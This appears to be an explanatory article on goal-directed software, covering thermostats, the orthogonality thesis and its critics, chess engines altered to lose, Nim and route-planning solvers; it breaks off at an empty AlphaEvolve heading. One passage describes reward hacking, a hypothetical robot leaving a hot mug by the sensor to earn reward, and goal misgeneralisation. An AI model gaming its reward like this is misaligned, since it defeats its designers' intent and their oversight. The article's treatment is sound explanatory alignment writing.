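# Existing software with arbitrary goals, and what it shows about goal-directed systems

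## What it means for software to have an arbitrary goal

A great deal of ordinary software pursues goals. A chess engine plays for checkmate, a satellite navigation system looks for the shortest drive, and the program that orders a social media feed selects for clicks and comments. Somebody chose each of these goals and could have chosen another. This freedom matters to a long-running dispute in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so nobody can count on an intelligent machine to be benevolent. Some critics accept this but reply that engineers rarely build the intelligence first and add the goal afterwards, because the two tend to develop together. People can change an existing program's goal and observe what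 happens to its ability, although this cannot settle how a superhuman machine would behave.

### The thermostat

The thermostat is the simplest machine in this debate. It has a sensor that measures the temperature of the room, a set point (the temperature someone wants) and a switch. The switch turns the heating on when the reading falls below the set point and off when it rises above it. A dial changes the set point, which is the thermostat's goal, and nothing else. If someone turns the dial from 18 to 21 degrees, the thermostat holds the room at 21 with the same sensor, switch and boiler.

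In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe goals and other mental qualities to a machine if doing so conveyed the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helped someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He allowed a thermostat three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. A wiring diagram is just as useful for a device this simple. McCarthy wrote that mental terms are most useful for systems whose structure people only partly know. They can help even when a program's full code is available, since simulating the program may be a billion times too slow.

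A goal is an outcome that we can usefully describe a system as trying to bring about. This description concerns the system's behaviour and doesn't imply that it has feelings. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong suggests informally that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An agent that ends up making ice cream in all circumstances has ice cream among its goals. The thermostat passes this test to a small degree, because the room returns to 21 degrees after someone opens a window or twenty guests arrive.

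The result supports few further conclusions, because "goal-directedness" is a vague concept, as AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out. The kind that economic pressure or training favours may differ from the kind that implies a zealous drive to control the universe. A thermostat, for example, is goal-directed in a sense that implies no such drive.

### Scores, searches and stand-ins

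Much goal-directed software does something that a thermostat does not do, which is search. An optimiser is a procedure that searches among options for one that scores high on an objective function, and the objective function is the formula or program that gives each possible outcome a score. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, splits the work into two questions, with paperclips as the example. How many paperclips would result from a given policy? And how can one find a policy for which the answer is high? A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. If U is the objective function and π a policy, an ideal optimiser picks

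π* = argmax over π of E[ U(outcome) | π ],

that is, the policy with the highest expected score. U occupies one slot in the formula. The predicting and comparing go on in the same way whatever fills the slot, and a good part of the intuition that goals are interchangeable comes from this picture. Real software does not always have the slot. The thermostat has a policy (heat below the set point, stop above it) but runs no search and computes no score.

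In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the designer specifies a numerical reward for the states the agent reaches or the actions it takes. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to increase the total reward. The reward is part of the training set-up, and the finished policy can run without it.

Designers can seldom directly measure what they want. A household wants to be comfortable, but its thermostat measures the air temperature at one spot on the hallway wall. That temperature is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. A proxy works well as long as it moves with that aim, and when a thermostat's proxy fails, the result is a cold bedroom. A more capable optimiser can do worse. A household robot that earns reward whenever the hallway sensor reads 21 degrees might learn to leave a hot mug beside the sensor.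 Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for scoring high on a stated objective in a way its author did not intend. Armstrong regards the underlying mistake as common in programming. People install exactly the goal they meant to, and realise later that it was not the one they wanted.

### Three senses of "arbitrary"

People call goals "arbitrary" in at least three ways. Often they mean only that the designer could have given the same machinery a different goal. A thermostat's set point of 21 degrees is arbitrary in this sense, and so is a chess program's goal of winning, though neither is foolish.

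Others use "arbitrary" to mean that the goal is pointless by human standards. Bostrom's examples are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi forever, and maximising the number of paperclips in the future. He adds that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human-like values. A pointless goal can still have plenty of structure for an optimiser to use. For example, a plan that yields ten paperclips is a start on a plan that yields twenty.

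Arbital imagines an agent whose goal is to make the SHA512 hash of a digitised quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a function that scrambles any input into a string of 512 bits. The smallest change to the input changes the output unpredictably, so a near miss doesn't help the agent decide where to look next. Nobody could work out how to do this, even if aliens offered a fortune for it. Self-contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, are impossible to achieve, but Armstrong points out that an intelligence can still have them. An agent that wants to disprove a basic rule of classical logic from within classical logic will soon see that it needs to prove the system inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

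Nearly all working software has a goal that is arbitrary in the sense of being freely chosen. Whether a goal is pointless is a matter of human taste and doesn't make it harder for a machine to pursue. A goal that lacks structure is harder to pursue, because it has no patterns that a skilled system could use.

### Where the goal sits

In some programs the goal is a separate piece of code, the objective function, which a programmer can edit to give the program a different goal. Armstrong observes that for agents designed this way, goals are trivially independent of intelligence, since one can substitute any utility function (an objective function that ranks outcomes for a rational agent). He distinguishes this from a utility function that only describes the preferences an agent already has. That kind of function is an observer's summary, so editing it does not change the agent.

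In other systems the goal is an input, which the user sets by turning a dial or typing in a destination while the system runs. The user can change the goal very easily, within limits that the builder has set. A thermostat accepts any temperature on its dial, but it does not accept a humidity. Even in these systems, then, the goal is only partly an input, because the thermostat's construction determines that the goal is a temperature.

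Goals are hardest to identify in systems that acquire them in training. The reward function is written in the training program, but training produces a network of numerical weights, and no particular part of that network has to correspond to the goal. Armstrong groups neural networks with evolved programs and human beings as agents with no clear, separate utility function to replace. To change such a system's goal, its developers generally have to train it further, and the goal it ends up with may differ from the one they rewarded. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays skilled in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach.

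### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with possible agents as points on it. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Fetching the mug is an instrumental goal for the robot because it helps the robot earn reward.

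Bostrom deliberately defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom gives a similar answer to those who believe that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them. Even if they are right, a machine could plan extremely well while lacking whatever further faculty is needed to grasp those truths.

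The thesis that an intelligent system could have any goal was a response to the view that a smarter AI would necessarily be good, because it would be smart enough to figure out what is right. In the comments on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, one reader recalls otherwise thoughtful people who held this view. Showing that a smart AI could possibly have bad goals is enough to refute it.

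Bostrom admits some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. For agents that humans could build, he claims only that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on their possible goals.

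One of Armstrong's arguments for this thesis starts with an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects it to a machine of human-level ability with some goal G. The machine queries the oracle about each available action and takes the one that best serves G. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to deny that such an oracle is possible, which Armstrong finds implausible, since any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. The argument is good if predictive skill is a component that can be detached and reused, but whether that holds in practice is an engineering question.

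Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form. The weak form says that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that optimises it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that the only difficulty it faces in pursuing the goal comes from the goal itself. In the thought experiment behind the strong form, aliens pay a million dollars for every paperclip. A person with that offer would have no special intellectual difficulty making paperclips, and would not forget to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way, and could treat eating or doing science as instrumental goals.

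In the discussion under the entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, suggested that the strong form of orthogonality should count as true if a paperclip maximiser can be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, under which any gap in efficiency shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was much too high under either standard. According to Arbital, Christiano gives real weight to the possibility that only some goals stay stable in powerful systems, such as goals about the system's own sensory data, because only those can be supervised properly during retraining. He regards most plausible failures of orthogonality as bad news, because he thinks that if some goals are unavailable, human values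 are more likely to be among them than making paperclips.

### Possible agents and likely ones

All these versions are claims about what can exist. Arbital uses the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that", and notes that some designs cannot have every goal. Its example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only concern its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis implies that nearly every combination of intelligence and goals is logically possible, but not that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal. Armstrong says the thesis is relevant in practice to people who build AI only as a warning that intelligence alone will not guarantee good goals.

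None of the arguments above supports the idea that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, or that a future AI's goal is something like a random draw from all possible goals, though the word "orthogonal" can suggest both. In the discussion of *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Ngo complains that people moved too quickly from showing that something is possible to calling it the default outcome. His opponent there compares the situation to a strange many-sided die. Someone who learns that most of its faces are bad should expect a bad roll, even knowing that the die is loaded. Ngo replies that the process of building things picks out a small part of the space of possibilities. The die is a reasonable guide for someone who knows nothing about how AI will come about, but a poor one for systems whose construction people can inspect, where the useful evidence is how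 the system acquired its goal.

### Garfinkel's challenge

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, centred his criticism on that. He accepts the orthogonality thesis as stated, but disputes a related claim that he named the process orthogonality thesis, which holds that the process of giving a system capabilities is independent of the process of giving it goals. In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Ngo words this claim more exactly, saying that development contains one subprocess that builds in intelligence and another that builds in goals, possibly at the same time, and that each could vary greatly without much affecting how well the other works.

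Garfinkel starts from the fact that agents come about through a series of changes, such as programmers adding and deleting lines of code, a learning algorithm updating a policy, or mutations altering a genome. If process orthogonality were true, we could separate fairly cleanly the changes that affect an agent's abilities from those that affect its goals. He thinks that very common changes affect both, and that no one can sort genes or policy updates into those for goals and those for abilities.

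The thermostat is one of his examples, even though it has a dial for setting its goal. Fitting a thermometer and wiring it to a boiler enables the device to control temperature, and also makes temperature the thing it controls. At no stage in its construction is it a competent controller without a goal. Another of his examples is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its evaluation function, which scored positions, both directed the machine towards winning and held much of its knowledge of how to win. In reinforcement learning, the goal and the competence are even more closely joined. An untrained network acts more or less at random, and the updates that make it skilful also make it look as if it is pursuing something.

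When Garfinkel took questions on the argument, one reader objected that most of the progress behind Deep Blue was in general computing, with the evaluation function applied later, and that a single learning method had mastered many different Atari games. Garfinkel agreed that some work is general, since better hardware helps with all kinds of agents. He also said he would not be surprised if adding a minus sign somewhere in Deep Blue's code made it fairly good at losing. But he maintained that a particular agent's goals and capabilities still form together during training.

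The reader also suggested that only final goals should count. On this view, a learning agent's final goal is to maximise its score, and this stays the same throughout training, however much its instrumental goals change as it improves. Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent's goal is its objective function or what its behaviour is usefully described as aiming at. The objective function is separate from the agent's skill and can be written down before training starts. On the behavioural view, an untrained agent hardly has a goal, and acquires one as it becomes competent. Garfinkel takes this view and doubts that there are principled answers to questions such as which of a cat's goals are final. The behavioural view also fits trained systems better, since it allows for an agent whose behaviour aims at something other than its reward, a failure that would be hard even to describe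 if the goal were the objective function.

Ngo considers process orthogonality somewhat true as an idealisation, since some interventions do affect only capabilities or only goals, but he thinks it fails under close examination. A commenter on his post agrees that the strong version is wrong, because an agent has to learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training. But the commenter thinks it very possible for an agent's abilities to improve faster than the match between its goal and its designer's.

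None of this refutes the claim about which agents can exist. No dial on a thermostat will turn it into a humidistat, which holds a room's humidity steady, because the thermostat's sensor and the equipment it controls are wrong for the job. Yet shops sell humidistats. Similarly, it may be impossible to give a finished AI system a new goal easily, even though someone could build an equally capable system with that goal from the start. Garfinkel's challenge bears on what developers should expect. If a system acquires its goals along with its skills, a developer may notice a bad goal early, because it spoils performance in training. Garfinkel says that his way of thinking about goals probably contributes to his relative optimism about alignment. For the same reason, though, a developer who dislikes the goal of a finished system may have no separate part to replace.

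Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to stop the detonation because people will die. Armstrong asks whether an ultra-smart bomb would be any different, and some people think that a truly general intelligence would question its goals. Existing software can't show whether they are right, but we can examine less capable systems, and there are three questions to ask about each one.

1. Where is the goal: in the code, in an input, or in the weights that training produced?
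2. What does it cost to change the goal, in effort and in lost skill?
3. Does the system pursue what its designer meant?

A user can change a thermostat's set point by turning the dial, but controlling humidity instead would require a new device, because the wiring determines that the thermostat responds to temperature. The thermostat also doesn't take account of what its designer meant it to achieve, so it will hold the hallway at 21 degrees all night while the bedrooms go cold.

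## Chess engines set to lose

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves by searching, which a thermostat does not do. Its goal of winning also has an obvious opposite, losing. Hobbyists have modified several strong engines to try to lose, mostly for fun. These programs test a remark by Ben Garfinkel, who expected that Deep Blue, with its goal reversed by a minus sign in its code, would be less good at losing than the original had been at winning, though perhaps still pretty capable.

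### Searching a small tree

An engine usually can't look ahead to the end of the game, so it judges unfinished positions with an evaluation function, which takes a position and returns a score. *Old rusty engine*, a programmer's blog post about a half-finished engine, describes this function as the heart of any chess program. The simplest kind counts material: one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. It then subtracts Black's total from White's and uses the difference as a proxy for White's chances of winning.

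Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has two replies to each. The engine plays out all six sequences on its internal board and evaluates the position at the end of each.

| White's move | Scores after Black's two replies | Value if Black tries to win | Value if Black tries to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 or −3 | −3 | +5 |
| B | +1 or +2 | +1 | +2 |
| C | 0 or −1 | −1 | 0 |

In a normal game Black picks the reply with the lower score, so White can count on −3 from A, +1 from B and −1 from C. White plays B. Move A could put White a rook ahead, but only if Black blundered. The engine works backwards from the final positions to its current move. Programmers call this procedure minimax, because one player maximises the score and the other minimises it.

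Real engines look much further ahead, and they save time with a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Once the engine knows that B guarantees +1, it looks at the first reply to C and finds a score of 0. C can't be worth more than 0, so the engine skips the second reply. When implemented correctly, the shortcut speeds up the search without changing the answer. In *Computer says no*, the same programmer reports going back to plain minimax because a bug in the pruning was producing strange lines of play.

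If the programmer puts a minus sign in front of the evaluation function, White aims for low scores. Because the engine uses the same function for both players, it treats Black as aiming for high ones. Black's highest-scoring replies lead to +5, +2 and 0, so White plays C. The programmer also has to reverse the score for checkmate, which many engines handle separately as an extremely large number. The engine still generates the same moves and reaches the same six positions, but it compares their scores the other way round.

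A cruder way to lose is to run the normal search, rank the moves and play the lowest-ranked one, which in this tree is A. This works well against an opponent who is trying to win, because Black will choose the reply that leads to −3. If Black is also trying to lose, A is the worst of the three moves, because Black will choose +5. The worst move in normal chess is therefore not always the best move for a player who wants to lose. Both methods also assume that a player with a low score is closer to losing, which is doubtful when the opponent doesn't want to win.

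### Elo World

The computer scientist Tom Murphy used the cruder method for a player he called worstfish, one of dozens of programs in a tournament he described in "Elo World", a paper in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2019* (2019). *Elo World, a framework for benchmarking weak chess engines* (Coulom, 2019) drew other chess programmers' attention to the paper, and some of them could not decide whether it was a joke. One of them explained that SIGBOVIK is a joke conference but that Murphy had really run the tournament. It took tens of thousands of hours of processor time, and the ratings are based on more than 400 games between every pair of players.

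Worstfish relies on Stockfish, probably the strongest open-source engine, at its lowest difficulty setting. For each legal move, it has Stockfish evaluate the resulting position from the opponent's side, and then it plays the move that leaves the opponent best off. This resembles the oracle-guided machine in Armstrong's argument for the orthogonality thesis, though Stockfish is a much more limited oracle. Its evaluations are also not quite suited to worstfish, because they assume that both sides will play strong moves from then on, while worstfish will keep playing bad ones.

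Murphy shows a game in which this mattered. The opponent, suicide_king, moves its king as close as it can to the enemy king and otherwise plays at random. On move 37 it could have checkmated worstfish with its queen, but it used the queen to capture a piece instead. That left worstfish with a single legal move, which was checkmate, and gave it one of its very few wins. A search that assumed worstfish would keep avoiding checkmate, and that the opponent might pass up a win, might have found this line in advance.

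Murphy measured the players with Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use. A player rated 400 points above another should win about nine games in ten. Some of his results, rounded to whole points, were:

| Player | How it chooses a move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| worstfish | The move that Stockfish judges best for the opponent | 189 |
| pacifist | Avoids checkmate, then checks, then captures | 287 |
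| alphabetical | The first legal move in alphabetical order | 321 |
| generous | Offers the opponent as much material as possible | 343 |
| no_i_insist | Tries to make the opponent accept the material | 378 |
| random_move | Any legal move, at random | 439 |
| stockfish0 | Stockfish at its lowest difficulty | 1336 |
| stockfish1m | Stockfish with a budget of a million positions per move | 2644 |

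Worstfish finished last, 251 points below random play. Under the Elo formula, that gap means an expected score of about one point in five against a random mover, counting a draw as half a point. Because the formula is symmetrical, counting every loss as a win would have reversed the ranking and put Worstfish first, 251 points above random play. The same engine at the same setting, playing to win, finished 896 points above random play. By this measure, the reversed engine kept some of its ability but lost a good deal of it, roughly as Garfinkel predicted.

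The comparison is rather unfair to worstfish, however. A strong player can checkmate a random mover without help, but worstfish can lose only if its opponent finds a checkmate, which random movers seldom do. Murphy found that the most aggressively bad players almost never won, even against each other, and mostly drew. The ratings also depend on which players take part. They often swung widely when Murphy added players, and he warned that the final ratings would probably shift if someone added more.

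The two generous players try to give their pieces away, yet both have higher ratings than alphabetical, which does not try to lose. Murphy attributes no_i_insist's rating to the draws it often reaches by exchanging all its pieces. A player with no pieces left has very little influence over how the game ends.

Elo ratings measure skill only when a player is trying to win, so a low rating can reflect either inability or a different goal. A commenter in *chess elo of random play* imagines an engine that flips a coin before each game, then plays the whole game as Stockfish on heads and as Worstfish on tails. It would score about 50% against both a grandmaster and a beginner, which would suggest that it is as strong as each. Worstfish's rating of 189 reflects how often it fails to win, but doesn't show that it has less chess ability than a random mover, since it needs Stockfish's evaluations to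 play so badly.

### Playing badly in public

Murphy's tournament inspired a bot named WorstFish, which has played on the chess site Lichess since June 2021. It uses Stockfish 14 to evaluate every legal move for a tenth of a second, or for a tenth of its remaining time if that is shorter. Its displayed rating of 1500 is only a starting figure, since it plays no rated games. It is generally easy to beat. In one game, a player rated 1223 checkmated it after it opened by pushing the pawns in front of its own king. Its creator therefore challenged visitors to lose to it instead.

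WorstFish doesn't always lose. One of its games on Lichess ended in stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, and another was a draw by repetition after 15 moves.

Other hobbyists have had similarly mixed results. *Blunderbot* describes a program that plays the move Stockfish 15.1 rates worst after ten seconds of analysis. Martin, a beginner-level bot on Chess.com, checkmated it in 28 moves. The site's automatic review classed only two of Blunderbot's moves in that game as blunders and eight as excellent, presumably because a player in a hopeless position can't make it much worse. When Blunderbot played against itself, the game lasted 218 moves and ended in stalemate.

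ecrucru (2018), in *Worse Chess*, took a more general approach and wrote an adapter that sits between a chess interface and almost any modern engine. The engine analyses several lines of play and ranks them, and the adapter passes on one from the bottom of the list. Nobody has to edit the engine, or even have its source code. In one of the sample games, the engines Komodo and Stockfish both played through the adapter, and Komodo delivered checkmate on its ninth move, which ecrucru's notes describe as unexpected.

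A few lines of code outside a chess engine are enough to reverse its goal, and the resulting program will lose reliably to anyone who is trying to win. An opponent that is also trying to lose is a harder test, because the program may be unable to avoid winning, or the game may end in a draw.

### The argument about the minus sign

Chess programmers argued about this test on the forum TalkChess in July 2021, after Birchfield (2021), in *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*, posted a link to Badfish, a modified Stockfish. Uri Blass, a regular on the forum, thought Badfish's programmer had done a bad job. He wrote that the best way to lose is to play well at first, because once the opponent has only a couple of pawns left and you have plenty of pieces, you can force the opponent to win. Another poster agreed that Badfish was all right at not winning but not good at making its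 opponents win.

Graham Laight doubted that anyone could force an unwilling opponent to win. A third poster pointed out that chess has a class of problems called selfmates, in which one side forces the other to deliver checkmate. Selfmates show that this is possible from positions the composer has chosen, but a player would have to reach such a position from the ordinary opening position.

Blass did so the next day, in a game against a program that moves at random. He had White, and by his nineteenth move he had captured every black piece except the king, as well as four of the eight pawns. From move 29 he gave material back, including both rooks, a knight and a queen, and used his other pieces to restrict where the black king could go. Along the way he promoted a pawn to get a second queen. On move 65 Black checkmated him by pushing a pawn, a move the program picked at random because Blass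 had left it so few other legal moves.

H. G. Muller, another chess programmer, wrote that an engine playing to lose should at first use much the same evaluation as one playing to win, not a negated one as people commonly assume. A player who wants to lose also wants a large material advantage, in order to capture all but the opponent's king and a few pawns and then force the opponent to make whatever moves are needed. An engine with a negated evaluation counts its own queen as minus nine points, so it gives the queen away and then lacks the pieces to force anything.

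Muller's point explains what is wrong with the minus sign. An evaluation function predicts how a game will turn out when both players are trying to win. An extra queen for White gets a high score because White would normally use it to win. If White is trying to lose and Black won't cooperate, White will use the queen differently, and the old prediction no longer applies, even with its sign reversed. The minus sign correctly reverses the engine's ranking of final results, but it also reverses the engine's assessment of what helps to bring those results about, and much of that assessment was already right.

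Carlos Canavessi replied that Blass's trick would work on a random mover, which can be steered anywhere, but not on an engine that also tries to lose. His example was Andworst, which the programmer of Andscacs had made by inverting that engine's evaluation so that it would always play the worst move. Andscacs was a strong engine, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki it came second in a 2016 world computer rapid championship with twelve wins and three draws. Canavessi said he had found it impossible even to draw against Andworst, but he gave no match results, so his claim rests on his own experience of playing it.

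The best evidence on his reply comes from people who accepted WorstFish's challenge. In the Lichess forum thread *Anybody ever lost to worstfish?*, several players say that they have made it checkmate them, and one explains how. The player captures most of WorstFish's pieces but leaves its queen, and blocks the position so that its remaining pieces have few moves. Then the player brings the two kings close together, preferably in a corner, and surrounds their own king with their own pieces so that it has no squares to escape to. Any check is then likely to be checkmate, and WorstFish has to give check if it has no other legal move.

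This is Blass's plan, and it works on an engine set to lose. Canavessi was wrong if he meant that it would work on no such engine. But WorstFish has the weakness Murphy described: it assumes its opponent will play strong moves, so it may miss a trap of this kind. An engine with an inverted evaluation assumes that both sides are trying to lose, and could avoid a forced checkmate if it saw it in time. Nobody in the thread reported trying Blass's plan on Andworst. Andworst would probably still be vulnerable once it had given its pieces away, since it might have no good moves left.

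### The same moves for opposite goals

Muller supported his argument with Nim, a game with a complete mathematical solution. Players take turns removing any number of sticks from one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last stick wins in one version and loses in the other. He wrote that the strategies for the two versions differ only when just one heap has more than one stick.

Take heaps of 3, 4 and 5. To find the right move, write the sizes in binary:

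- 3 is 011
- 4 is 100
- 5 is 101

A player wants to leave an even number of 1s in each column. The left and right columns each have two, but the middle column has only one, from the heap of 3. Taking two sticks from that heap reduces it to 1, or 001, and makes every column even. This is the only move that does so, and it is the right move whether the player wants to take the last stick or avoid taking it.

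Suppose the opponent now takes one stick from the heap of 4, leaving 1, 3 and 5. The player should take three from the heap of 5, again in either version, leaving 1, 3 and 2. The opponent then takes one from the heap of 2, leaving 1, 1 and 3. Only one heap now has more than one stick, and for the first time the player needs to know the goal.

- To win by taking the last stick, the player takes all three sticks from the large heap. The opponent takes one of the two that remain, and the player takes the last.
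- To avoid taking the last stick, the player takes two and leaves three heaps of one. The opponent takes a stick, the player takes another, and the opponent is left with the last.

A program written for one version would need a change only at this late stage to play the other perfectly. A program told instead to make the wrong move on every turn would play both badly. Against a competent opponent, it would give up control of the game at the start and could not later force that opponent to take the unwanted stick.

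Material plays the role in chess that even columns play in Nim. An engine set to win and an engine set to lose to an opponent who doesn't want to win both do well to capture pieces early, so material advantage is an instrumental goal that serves two opposite final goals. Bostrom similarly argued that intelligent agents in general could be expected to seek some of the same means, such as resources, whatever their final goals. Chess is a weaker case than Nim because nobody has a complete solution that shows where the two strategies diverge. The shared goal also depends on the opponent, since a player who wants to lose to a grandmaster who is trying to win doesn't need to capture anything and can give away the queen.

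### What carries over to a new goal

If the rules of chess change along with the goal, material may lose its old value. In losing chess, also known as antichess or giveaway, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces and must capture whenever possible, so each side can force the other's moves. *Losing chess* describes how White loses by force after opening with a quiet-looking pawn move to d3. Black offers a pawn that White's bishop has to take, and White then has to make a long series of captures. The mathematician Mark Watkins proved in 2017 that White can always win at losing chess by starting with a pawn to e3 instead.

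Murphy couldn't simply enter a losing-chess engine in his tournament. Such engines are built to lose their pieces, but their strategies depend on compulsory capture, and an ordinary opponent can decline to capture. They can use the same basic search as a normal engine, looking through moves and replies and working backwards from the scores, but they need a list of legal moves under the losing-chess rules and an evaluation that fits those rules.

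The new evaluation can't just be the old one with the signs reversed, either. *Losers Chess Basics Part 2* is a guide to a related variant, in which players keep their kings and the side that is reduced to a bare king wins. According to the guide, when each side has a blocked pawn left, the side with more rooks and queens usually wins, even though these pieces might seem a burden. Strong pieces give a player more moves to choose from and more ways to force the opponent's moves.

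A good evaluation takes a lot of work to build. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by running huge numbers of games on volunteers' computers, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. By June 2018 the testing system had 1,130 testers and 162 developers. They were trying to make Stockfish the strongest player in the world, so what they learned about the value of a pawn or the safety of a king is about how to win. Their work on making the search faster and more selective is more likely to be useful for another goal.

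AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, has no handwritten evaluation to replace. It plays against itself and uses the results to train a neural network, which suggests moves to search and predicts who will win. In 2020 DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik tried the program on nine altered versions of chess. In one version players could not castle, and in another pawns could move sideways. A third made stalemate a win for the player who forces it, which changes the goal but not how the pieces move. The team used the same search and training method for all nine versions but trained a new network for each.

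These engines offer some support to both sides of the argument about process orthogonality. The search and the training method work for many goals, so a large part of the engineering is independent of the goal. But the evaluation combines the goal with much of the skill, as Garfinkel said of Deep Blue's. Someone who changes AlphaZero's goal before training has little to rewrite, but has to run the training again. Putting a minus sign on the evaluation after training is easy, but the resulting engine prefers the right result without knowing much about how to get it. OpenAI researchers once reversed a sign by accident while training a language model, but in that case training continued and the model learned from the reversed score.

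### The edge of the board

A chess engine's goal covers only the board that the program represents, whether it plays to win or to lose. Murphy cleared Stockfish's board before every move and gave it only the current position. Chess games can be drawn by repetition, but Stockfish had no record of earlier positions, so it sometimes repeated moves until the game was a draw, even when it could have won.

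In Birchfield's thread, Laight suggested resigning on the first move as a simpler way to lose. This meets the stated goal, but it is so clearly not what anyone wanted that Murphy had banned resignation from his tournament. The ban was meant for people writing new players, since an engine that searches only legal chess moves will never find resignation, which doesn't move a piece.

WorstFish tries to lose only through the moves it plays. It could lose almost any timed game by letting its own time run out, but it spends at most a tenth of its remaining time on each move, looking for the worst one. In *Anybody ever lost to worstfish?*, one player reports losing to it on time while a piece down.

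## Search programs that accept any scoring function

Some search programs have no built-in goal, so the user writes one before each run. A chess engine, by contrast, is built to win and has to be modified to make it lose. Companies have used such goal-free programs for decades to plan deliveries and staff rotas. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, extends the idea to any goal a user can write as a program that returns a score.

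### Planners and solvers

An automated planner needs a starting situation, a list of possible actions and a goal. Each action has conditions and effects. For example, a driver can unload a parcel at a house only if the van is there with the parcel inside, and afterwards the parcel is at the house. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. The user can change the goal from "the parcel is at the house" to "the parcel is at the depot" by editing one line of input, and the planner uses the same search procedure. Anything not specified in the goal can end up in any state, so a plan that delivers the parcel may leave the van outside the house overnight.

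Integer programming suits decisions that come in whole numbers, such as how many vans to send. The user writes an objective function, usually a cost to minimise, and a set of constraints that any plan must satisfy. Most solvers start by allowing fractions, because that problem is much easier. The cheapest fractional plan might use half a van. No whole-number plan can cost less, so the cost of this plan is a lower bound. The solver then splits the problem into one case with no vans and another with at least one, and solves each, again allowing fractions. It drops a case once that case's lower bound exceeds the cost of a whole-number plan it has already found, much as a chess engine skips replies that can't affect its choice. When no cases remain, the solver has proved that its best plan is the cheapest. The procedure is the same whether the objective is measured in pounds, minutes or tonnes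 of carbon.

Suppose a kitchen sends hot lunches to three care homes, Elm, Oak and Lime. Each van costs £40 to send out, plus £1 for every minute on the road. Elm is 20 minutes from the kitchen, Oak 30 and Lime 40. The drive from Elm to Oak takes 20 minutes, from Oak to Lime 30, and from Elm to Lime 50. There are seven possible routes:

| Homes on the route | Minutes on the road | Cost | Last lunch arrives after |
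|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 40 | £80 | 20 minutes |
| Oak | 60 | £100 | 30 minutes |
| Lime | 80 | £120 | 40 minutes |
| Elm, Oak | 70 | £110 | 40 minutes |
| Oak, Lime | 100 | £140 | 60 minutes |
| Elm, Lime | 110 | £150 | 70 minutes |
| Elm, Oak, Lime | 110 | £150 | 70 minutes |

Each route gets a variable x, which is 1 if a van drives the route and 0 if not. Numbering the routes from the top of the table, the kitchen's manager asks the solver to minimise

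80x₁ + 100x₂ + 120x₃ + 110x₄ + 140x₅ + 150x₆ + 150x₇.

One constraint for each home ensures that exactly one van visits it. For Elm, the constraint is x₁ + x₄ + x₆ + x₇ = 1.

Five plans satisfy these constraints. The cheapest sends one van to all three homes for £150, but lunch reaches Lime cold after 70 minutes. The manager wanted every lunch to arrive within 45 minutes but never wrote that down. Adding this constraint removes the last three routes, and the solver then sends one van to Elm and Oak and another to Lime, for £230. If the manager had also forgotten to require a visit to each home, the cheapest plan would have been to send no vans.

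The manager might prefer to discourage late lunches rather than forbid them, by adding a charge to the objective for every minute of lateness. At £1 a minute, the single-van plan, which reaches Lime 25 minutes late, costs £175 and is still cheaper than the punctual plan at £230. The punctual plan becomes the cheapest only when the charge exceeds £3.20 a minute. To find that figure, the manager would have to compare the alternatives, which the solver was meant to do.

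### How AlphaEvolve works

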